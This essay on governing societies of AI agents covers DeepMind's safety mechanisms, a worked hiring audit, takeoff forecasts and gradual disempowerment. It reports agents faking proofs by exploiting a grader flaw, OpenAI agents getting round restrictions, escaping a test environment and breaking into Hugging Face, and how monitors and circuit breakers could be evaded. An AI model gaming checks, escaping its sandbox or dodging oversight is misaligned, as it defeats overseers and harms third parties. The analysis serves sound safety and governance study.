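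Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that giving agents equal budgets does not make them equally good at bargaining. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes a test of this at Anthropic, where Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 employees during one week in December 2025. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair almost exactly as often as the others did. They could not see the better deal they had missed, so a system that relies on complaints would not have detected their disadvantage.

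The second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), considers a "patchwork AGI", in which agents that each fall short of AGI become generally capable by combining their skills. This could happen unnoticed, because developers test single systems. The team therefore suggests watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

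The team proposes four layers of protection: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. The market rules are the most concrete. The team identified some of the weaknesses in the table, and this report adds the others.

| Mechanism | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gated sandbox | Agents reach outside data and systems only through approved channels, and people confirm important actions | Agents can produce more requests than people can check |
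| Identity | Each agent, including one that another agent creates, has an unforgeable identifier linked to a legal owner | The owner may be a shell company |
| Ledger | Agents add records that nobody can later rewrite | It preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones |
| Reputation and deposits | A good record opens more doors, and an agent that takes on a risky job lodges a deposit, which it loses for misconduct | Someone has to detect the misconduct |
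| Circuit breakers | A sudden surge in dealings, or the hoarding of computing power, triggers higher fees, slower trading or a halt | Patient agents can stay below the threshold |
| Taxes on side effects | An agent pays more to store text that repeats what a shared database already holds | Someone has to put a price on the harm |

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on detection. Suppose an owner gains g if an agent cheats and gets away with it, the chance of detection is p, and the deposit is B. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

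p × B > (1 − p) × g

If the gain is $200 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $1,800. If the chance is one in a hundred, it has to exceed $19,800, which would keep many honest small firms out of the market. Better detection is therefore more useful than heavier penalties. The deposit also deters the owner directly, but it deters the agent only if training has made the agent careful with the owner's money.

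Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single measure to be enough, and rely on the layers failing in different ways. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful act in ten. If the layers fail independently, one act in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a fault they all share, such as relying on the same false log entry, about one in 100 gets through.

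"Artificial symbiotic intelligence" also warns that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Buyers would then choose the careless ones, pushing careful agents out of the market. The paper proposes a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This works when customers bear the harm themselves, but less well when it falls on others.

*Distributional AGI Safety* argues that a society of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions between agents instead of trying to align hidden reasoning inside one mind. This would be an advantage, provided the agents interact where overseers can see them.

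### An audit from evidence to appeal

The March paper describes its hiring audit in only one sentence. The example below shows how the audit might work, with invented figures and some of the DeepMind mechanisms added.

1. **Evidence.** The labour department's agent requests the firm's records of 1,000 applications. The firm's hiring system has had to enter every decision in a ledger, so the firm cannot quietly delete the awkward ones.
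2. **Test.** The agent finds that the system shortlisted 20 per cent of the men and 13.75 per cent of the women. The women's rate is 69 per cent of the men's. American regulators have since 1978 generally treated a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of disparate impact, which means that an apparently neutral process puts one group at a disadvantage. Chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in a hundred times.
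3. **Reply.** The firm's own agent answers with figures for each post.
4. **Decision.** An official reads both sides and decides whether the firm broke the law.
5. **Appeal.** The losing side goes to court. The court's AI system repeats the calculations from the ledger, and a judge rules.

The firm's reply in the third step might look like this:

| Post | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
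| Engineer | 100 of 400 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Office assistant | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Both posts | 120 of 600 (20%) | 55 of 400 (13.75%) |

For each post, the system treated men and women alike. The overall gap arose because most of the women applied for the post that was harder to get. Auditors who stopped after the second step would have wrongly accused the firm.

An audit that ended with the third might wrongly clear it if, for example, the agent that placed the firm's advertisements had shown the engineering post mainly to men. The records of who saw the post belong to an advertising company, and the labour department may have no power to inspect them.

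The ledger is also limited because it shows only what the hiring system wrote down, and language models often give reasons that differ from what actually determined their output. The auditor would do better to send the system pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. But even this test would miss some faults. Baronchelli cites work by Laurito and colleagues, who found that AI assistants prefer descriptions written by a language model to descriptions written by people, more strongly than human judges do. A hiring system with this bias would give lower rankings to applicants who wrote their own letters. An auditor built on a similar model would read the letters and find the ranking sensible, and statistics wouldn't reveal the bias because nobody records which letters were written by a model.

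The official's review in the fourth step may become a formality. If the agent delivers 100 findings a day, an official working eight hours has less than five minutes for each. Tomašev and colleagues warn that volume could make human checks infeasible, or that a capable system might manipulate the people who do them. The department could have its official examine a random sample in depth and leave the rest pending, but it would then have to accept auditing fewer firms than its software could.

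Appeals would also favor firms over applicants. A firm that the department accuses has the finding in writing and lawyers to contest it. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the system compared her with other applicants, much as the people with weaker agents at Anthropic didn't know what they had lost. Unless the law requires the firm to tell her, appeals will correct false accusations more often than false acquittals.

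Finally, a labour department's AI can audit a company only if the government wants the audit done. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which the March paper's example relies on.

### What groups of agents did in 2026

Google DeepMind has tested a society of agents that had roles and a rule against cheating but almost no enforcement. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes the experiment, which six DeepMind researchers published in early September. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the roles of different mathematicians and asked them to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed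 the automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that they would be caught, but only the grader could catch them.

In the first 57 minutes the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. The grader added that agent's work to the library, where other agents learned from it, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the 34 remaining problems. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter protested by auditing proofs, boycotting the false ones or filing complaints. Some alerted the human supervisors through a tool meant for reporting software bugs, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

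More agents protested than cheated, but the protest failed. Le Fil IA's *DeepMind teste 100 agents IA dans une simulation* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, attributes this to the protesters having no way to enforce the rules. They could point out a false proof but not remove it from the library. The DeepMind Institute later published an essay about the episode, *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm*.

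Some of the mechanisms in *Distributional AGI Safety* would not have helped. The cheats would have gained reputation, because the grader's approval counted as success. A deposit would have deterred nobody while the grader had no chance of detecting the trick. A circuit breaker might also have missed the cheating, because the swarm's speed not quite doubled, from one problem every 92 seconds on average to one every 48. A person would have noticed at once that notoriously hard problems were being solved with one-line proofs, but a circuit breaker can respond to that warning sign only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

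The simplest fix would have been to let an objecting agent suspend a proof until a different checker, or a person, had looked at it. Cheaters could abuse that power by suspending honest work, so objections would need a limit or a deterrent against misuse. The experiment was a single run with one model, and the researchers had not set out to study cheating, so it can't establish how often swarms divide like this. But it does show that agents may investigate cheating unasked, which is the part of enforcement that takes the most work.

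OpenAI's agents caused two incidents outside the laboratory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, reports that agents meant to read the internet but not write to it during a test found a way in mid-June to post on an obscure German wiki. They left some 18,000 messages there, pooled answers and exchanged techniques for getting round their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out. In a more serious incident later that summer, OpenAI's agents again set up their own means of communication, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

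These cases count against the claim that societies of agents are easy to watch. The agents on the wiki talked openly, but no overseer had thought to look there. Outside researchers found the posts, which carried no verified identity, and identified OpenAI's agents from what the agents wrote about themselves. OpenAI could stop the agents quickly because it ran all of them, but nobody could do the same with agents that had many different owners.

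### Good agents in a badly behaved group

Training each agent well is necessary but not enough to make a group behave well. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) illustrates this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and come home with nothing, while the ten that carry on come home with a catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time. If a tenth of the captains who still turn back gave up doing so after each trip, those turning back would be in the minority after six trips.

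Bariach and Law call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if its interactions produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted by aligning each agent separately. Baronchelli and his colleagues observed something similar when they rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as a partner. Whole populations came to favour one name strongly even though no agent preferred it when tested alone, so testing agents individually could miss a group's preference.

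A developer can reply that safer agents still make a group safer, and Bariach and Law agree. The DeepMind swarm also suggests that good conduct can spread a little without reward. But all 100 of its agents ran on the same model with the same ban on cheating, and they still split into cheats and protesters, so training agents identically doesn't guarantee that they will behave alike.

The objection therefore supports institutional alignment more than it weakens it. But it also makes alignment more work, because someone has to test agents together, and 20 kinds of agent form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Identifying participants is also harder than it was for the fishers of Alanya, who knew one another's boats. Someone can launch a thousand copies of an agent overnight under new names, so Tomašev and colleagues require agents to have a verified identity before entering the market.

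### Disputes between platforms

Baronchelli objects that no one may have the authority to enforce rules across different companies' systems. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents strictly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. An owner authorises the deals an agent makes within its instructions, but thousands of these deals also produce going prices and standard terms that bind everybody without anyone having authorised them.

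In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to set prices for the same out-of-print biology textbook. Each day, one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other, which probably didn't own a copy and meant to buy one if an order came, set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 a round. At that rate, a $50 book would have taken 55 rounds to reach $23,698,655.93, the price at which the biologist Michael Eisen found it.

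Amazon could have stopped this with a price limit, since both sellers used its site. If they had traded on two sites, each site's operator could truthfully have said that its own seller had broken no rule. Collusion between pricing programs is even harder to stop, because competition regulators usually look for an agreement and the programs can collude without one. Baronchelli cites experiments in which such programs, including some built on language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

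The March paper's answer would be that governments' systems check private ones. This works within a country whose regulator can demand records from every platform involved. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists international coordination among its legal measures, which identifies the difficulty but doesn't solve it. Baronchelli rejects a single sovereign and prefers to divide powers among institutions, as in markets. An exchange can halt trading within seconds, a regulator can investigate for months and impose a fine, and a court can order compensation. This arrangement is slow and has many gaps, but it can operate without a world authority and doesn't give one body control over everyone's agents.

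His test is whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to correct it. In the hiring case, the woman who never saw the engineering advertisement would have to persuade the labour department, the firm and the advertising company, and each could refer her to the next.

### A person who answers for it

Neely, who wants a named person to answer for the whole system, would start with that person instead. A regulator can't inspect an assembly that keeps re-forming itself, but it can ask who designed the orchestration, what that person allowed the system to do, and who answers when it does something nobody intended.

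A rule of this kind is easy to adopt, and it fits the identity scheme in *Distributional AGI Safety*, where responsibility for an agent passes to the owner even if another agent created it. But it can leave a person taking the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. An executive who answers for a hiring system should therefore be able to halt it, read its logs and refuse changes to its scaffold.

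The rule fits one company's system much better than a market. No executive was responsible for the price of the biology textbook. In Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, Matija Franklin, who co-wrote both DeepMind papers, asks the philosopher Christian List whether the law could treat a swarm itself as an agent. List helped develop the theory that firms and states are agents with goals of their own. The comparison is useful, but a firm also has an address, assets that a court can seize and directors whom a judge can summon. A swarm that forms for an afternoon has none of these unless a law requires them before it starts, which again means requiring registered owners and deposits.

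Farrell and Shalizi doubt the larger hope behind all these schemes, and argue that AI does not free bureaucracy from its human limits. Some of those limits are practical, and AI can ease them. The labour department's agent reads 1,000 applications in minutes, and the March paper's regulator with spreadsheets is outmatched. Other limits come from disagreement among people. In the hiring case, the same ledger showed a damning ratio for the firm as a whole and a clean record for each post. No calculation can settle which comparison the law should use, or whether the firm should be responsible for the company that placed its advertisements. Legislators and judges have to decide these questions, and people who lose by their decisions will want to argue with someone who has the power to change them.

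## One system or many: the competing forecasts

Courts and regulators can correct a mistake only if they have time to notice it. If AI improves gradually across thousands of firms, institutions can develop alongside it. But if one project pulls far ahead within months, its owners, or the system itself, may be beyond legal control before a court can act. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which scenario was more likely in a long exchange of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Much of the present disagreement about societies of agents goes back to that exchange.

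### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky thought that a single project could pull ahead. A system able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, as in Good's argument, and might go from unimpressive to far beyond any person in weeks or even hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction died away as long as each atom that split caused, on average, slightly less than one other to split. The last layer raised that average to about 1.0006, and the reaction began to double every couple of minutes.

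Hanson started from the history of economic growth. Hutter (2012) gives Hanson's figures in *Can Intelligence Explode?*: the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought intelligent machines might bring another such change, after which the economy could double every month or even every week. He expected growth to be fast but widely shared. Farming and industry spread because people copied, traded and bought one another's inventions, and no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world. He argued that AI projects would also need a large stock of knowledge and tools, and would get most of it from others.

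How far one project can pull ahead depends largely on how quickly its rivals copy its improvements. If a project improves its AI by 10 per cent a month and rivals copy each improvement six months later, its lead never exceeds 77 per cent (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). If it improves by 10 per cent a week and rivals still need six months, its AI will be about twelve times as good as theirs (1.1²⁶ ≈ 11.9). The very fast growth that Hanson thought possible therefore makes Yudkowsky's worry more serious, unless copying speeds up as well.

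So far the record is mixed. Language models draw on a huge stock of human knowledge, as Hanson would have expected, but one general training method works across nearly every subject, which fits Yudkowsky better. Several companies have strong models, so no project has left all the others behind. But only a handful can afford to compete, far fewer than the number of producers in an economy of farms and factories.

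### Collective superintelligence and AI services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence: a mind that works like a human one but much faster, a mind of higher quality, and what he called a *collective superintelligence*, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Such a collective would do best on problems that divide easily into parts. Bostrom added that if its members became more and more closely integrated, they might end up as a single mind, so he saw the difference between one and many as a matter of degree. However, much of the book is about the danger that one project would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

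K. Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, moved further from the idea of a single mind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each doing a limited job and then stopping. A firm that wants a bridge might use one service to design it, another to check the loads and a third to estimate the cost. Services can also develop new AI services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any system rewriting itself or pursuing a lasting goal.

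Drexler was right that superhuman ability doesn't require a single agent with goals of its own. But customers save little time if they have to connect the services and approve every step themselves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that human feedback is slow and expensive. This pushes developers towards systems that act with less supervision. The agents now on sale do much of the connecting that Drexler left to people.

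### Four routes to superintelligence

Google DeepMind released *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and revised it in November. That month, its lead author, Genewein, presented the paper's four routes to general readers in his essay for the Institute.

| Route | How AI would get beyond human level | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | Whether more resources will keep producing new abilities |
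| New paradigms | Researchers find methods very different from today's | Nobody can forecast such inventions |
| Agent collectives | Many agents of roughly human level work together, under central direction or through markets | Researchers understand little about how complex groups behave |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI | The gains may accelerate or soon fade |

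Genewein and colleagues set the minimum for arrival at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a year or less.

The collective route matters most if the other routes stall. If no single model ever gets much beyond human level but computing power keeps growing, the number of AI systems developers can run might grow about 25-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 copies of a human-level system could run more than 15 million three years later. An organisation of that many human-level systems might be superhuman as a whole.

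It isn't clear which problems a collective could solve. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's fourteen authors, suspects that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observation. A model that had learned only what people knew before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Models can still achieve a lot with existing concepts, since the paper's list of achievements for 2026 includes an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues think a collective might reach superintelligence even if Lerchner is right about single models. That is plausible for problems that mainly need speed or many workers. But if one copy can't form a concept, it isn't clear why a million copies with the same training could, unless they also run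 experiments and learn from the results.

### The coordination threshold

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an October essay for the Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) give coordination a more exact role. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors argue that the great economic changes will come when AI agents pass a threshold in working together, not simply when they become more skilled. The mathematics is in a companion paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026).

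The model addresses a question the economist Ronald Coase made famous: why doesn't one giant firm employ everybody? In the paper's worked example, a firm has m workers, who may be people or AI agents, and each produces on average

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is competence, meaning skill at the tasks themselves. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the last term, c measures coordination. Workers gain by building on one another's results, but they also have more colleagues to attend to as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the losses eventually outweigh the gains, and output per worker is highest when

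m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

Most people in the example have c = 0.75, which gives a best firm size of six. With c = 0.9 the best size would be 16 or 17, and with c = 0.99 it would be 174. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call agents with c above 1 "supercooperative".

Greater competence raises everyone's output but leaves the best firm size unchanged. To calculate a firm's competence, the model averages each skill across its workers, then takes the harmonic mean of the averages, so a low average in any one skill pulls the result down sharply. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. Suppose an AI system scores 4 in both. It is more than twice as competent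 as any of these people alone, but a firm staffed by its copies would produce less per worker than a mixed human firm that was equally large and equally well coordinated, a difference that tests of single systems would not reveal.

Imas and colleagues argue that copies of one model might pass the threshold when people cannot, because copies can share everything they are working with and pursue one objective. People forget things, lose detail when they hand over work, and have their own careers to think about. Today's agents fall well short, though. Imas and colleagues cite evidence from Toby Ord and others that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Agents that communicated solved as many ARC-AGI-3 tasks as four times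 as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team.

In the model, if AI agents only become more skilled, firms may get smaller, since a human manager can do more with a few agents. When coordination passes the threshold, competition suddenly favours a giant AI firm. As AI improves further, that firm shrinks because fewer agents can supply the whole market.

The change might be less sudden in practice, because the formula gives firms of very different sizes similar output per agent. With c at 0.99, a firm of 1,000 agents produces only about 1 per cent less per agent than a firm of the best size, 174. With c at 1.01, it produces less than 3 per cent more per agent than a firm of 174. Under perfect competition such margins decide which firms survive, but in a real market a regulator or loyal customers could easily outweigh them. Imas and colleagues chose this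 formula to make the numbers concrete, and they present their results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. Using a single value of c is also a simplification, since the success of agent teams has varied so much with the task.

The model supports Bratton and colleagues' view that what agents can do together matters more than what each can do alone. But it also predicts that if agents become very good at working together, a few large firms will own most of them. In a note on the essay, Imas says that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, and expects AI's effects to show up in wages before employment or market structure.

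### Recursive self-improvement as the rival account

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the best-known version of the rival account in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In it, a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027 and its research a few months later. Each model does much of the work of building the next. Soon most of the company's human researchers have little to contribute, and by the end of the year the company has a superintelligence. Several of the scenario's authors thought the real process would probably take longer.

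Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026).

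Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research is getting harder too, AI could be contributing a great deal while overall progress only stays on trend. But a company can add AI researchers much faster than it can train people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

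A simple equation separates the possible outcomes. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that it grows at the rate

k × A^(1 + e)

where k is a constant. If e is zero, every doubling takes equally long. If e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the ever-quicker redesigns in the fastest version of Good's argument. If e is −1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The value of e depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the research is getting harder, and nobody has measured it reliably. It might also fall when researchers have to wait for experiments or new factories, which are hard to speed up. Naam, who doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains, is equally sceptical of a rapid takeoff through self-improvement in the near future.

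Genewein and colleagues divide self-improvement into three kinds, each with a parallel in human evolution. AI systems can improve the code and chips that determine how they learn, much as genes shape how people learn. They can produce proofs, tools and data that later systems use, as human culture does. And they can specialise and cooperate, which frees resources for more specialists, just as Einstein could work out general relativity only because other people grew his food.

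Human genes have changed so slowly that culture and cooperation account for most of the recent gains in what people can do. AI systems can change their own designs quickly, so Genewein and colleagues think this kind of change may matter much more for AI than genetic change has for humans. That is a specific reason to doubt that the next intelligence explosion must resemble earlier ones.

But the rival forecast also has a social element. In *AI 2027*, the leading company speeds up its research by running 200,000 copies of one model, which together do the work of a very large staff. The AI Futures Project and Bratton and colleagues both expect large numbers of agents. They disagree more about whether those agents will form a single company's research department or something closer to a city.

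### Are copies of one model a society?

*From AGI to ASI* allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for superintelligence at the level of large organisations, partly to avoid having to distinguish an individual from a collective. This choice is sensible for measuring ability, but it leaves open who is in control.

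A company might use 10,000 copies of one model to answer customers. During the day, each copy talks to different people and learns different things. Customers tell one copy about a faulty batch of kettles and tell another that a delivery firm has gone bankrupt. At night, the company trains the model on all the conversations and replaces every copy with the new version, so by morning each copy has learned from what all of them heard.

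During the day this resembles a society, because knowledge is scattered and the copies gain by exchanging it. Overnight the copies share what they have learned more directly than people can, by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience would make to the network. Bostrom thought such close integration might turn a collective into one mind.

Copies of one model can still behave differently. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 100 AI mathematicians ran on the same model, and some cheated while others protested. But a human employee who protests can resign, take her knowledge elsewhere and perhaps testify against her employer, while a copy can do none of this unless the company running it allows it. The company can also retrain or delete the copy.

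The way agents work best today is also evidence against the idea of a society. According to Anthropic, agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble working together as long-lived equals with their own goals and no fixed hierarchy. Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that current collectives benefit mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial. A chief executive with AI subordinates could, in a sense, talk to all of them, so a large organisation might need far fewer layers of management than one staffed by humans.

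Thousands of copies of a model owned by one firm can divide labour, because they can hold different information and make different choices. But for most political purposes they are one system, because they don't have separate interests that they can defend. Even a dozen different models under different owners would be much closer to a society.

### Is plurality safer?

A world with many independent systems has an advantage over a world with one, because a bad goal in one system needn't be in the others and no owner can command them all. But that protects people only if some of the systems remain on their side. In 2012 Hutter described an intelligence explosion in which having many systems doesn't help the people outside. It takes place inside a software society of numerous autonomous agents that compete with one another. In his account, people outside could at first record events and study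 them in slow motion, but before long they would understand almost nothing. If the society needed ever more matter for its computers, people would have to compete with it for resources and would probably lose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without an intelligence explosion or a takeover.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
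2. Competition rewards any firm or government that replaces people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people lose the power that came from being needed. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies can afford to ignore its citizens, as some governments that live on oil do.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Wealthy AI-run firms influence governments, for example, and AI-made media influence voters.
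5. Eventually people may no longer have the means to reverse the process.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks. A manager who replaces a department with AI is acting reasonably, and if she refuses, a competitor may take her customers. The process is harder to stop when many firms and agents are involved, because no single person can halt it.

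The third step is the most open to doubt. Pensioners no longer work, yet they have great influence in most democracies because they vote and own property. People without jobs might keep their influence in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live in states whose police, soldiers and officials are people, who might refuse to cancel an election. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed orders, votes and property would count only as far as the people giving the orders chose to respect them. Ordinary people's influence may therefore depend more on who staffs the police, army and civil service than on whether they themselves have jobs.

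One argument for symbiosis as a political goal also starts from obedient AI. Most alignment research tries to produce AI that does what its operators intend. But an AGI that reliably did so would give its operators enormous power. They could use it as a weapon or to make a dictatorship permanent, or they could use it to run a state so completely that they eventually lost control of it. This danger would last as long as obedient AGI did. Bostrom distinguishes such lasting risks from those that end with a transition. The risk from misaligned AI is mostly of the second kind, because it would largely disappear once developers had learned to align AI and done so. Obedient AI could still be misused in any year after that, and if the chance of a disastrous misuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

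Dividing obedient AGI among several operators may not remove this danger. A balance like nuclear deterrence depends on everyone recognising an attack, but an AGI could cause damage through hidden, deniable steps. Laws restricting who may use the system would not be enough either, because an obedient system would help a leader break them.

The proposed remedy is AGI that liberal democracies develop as a project shared across generations and that no one in particular owns. It would work for human welfare and respect rights, but resist any person or group that tried to take it over. Its models are institutions such as universities, an energy system and a constitutional court. This is a more demanding idea of symbiosis than the one in the September essay, because it requires that no one be able to command the AGI, whether it is one system or many. A network of agents that one company can retrain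 overnight could be deeply entangled with people's lives and still be under that company's control.

A system able to resist a dictator might also resist a justified correction. Genewein and colleagues describe corrigibility, which means cooperating when people intervene to change or stop a system, as an answer to the risk that AI will try to avoid being shut down. They add that nobody has yet turned the theory into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems. An independent AGI would have to accept correction from some people and not others, and tell them apart during a coup, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government. Its designers could require a court, a parliament and a regulator to agree before anyone changed it. But a company or an army with its own copy of the weights could train that requirement out of the copy, so somebody would also have to guard the weights.
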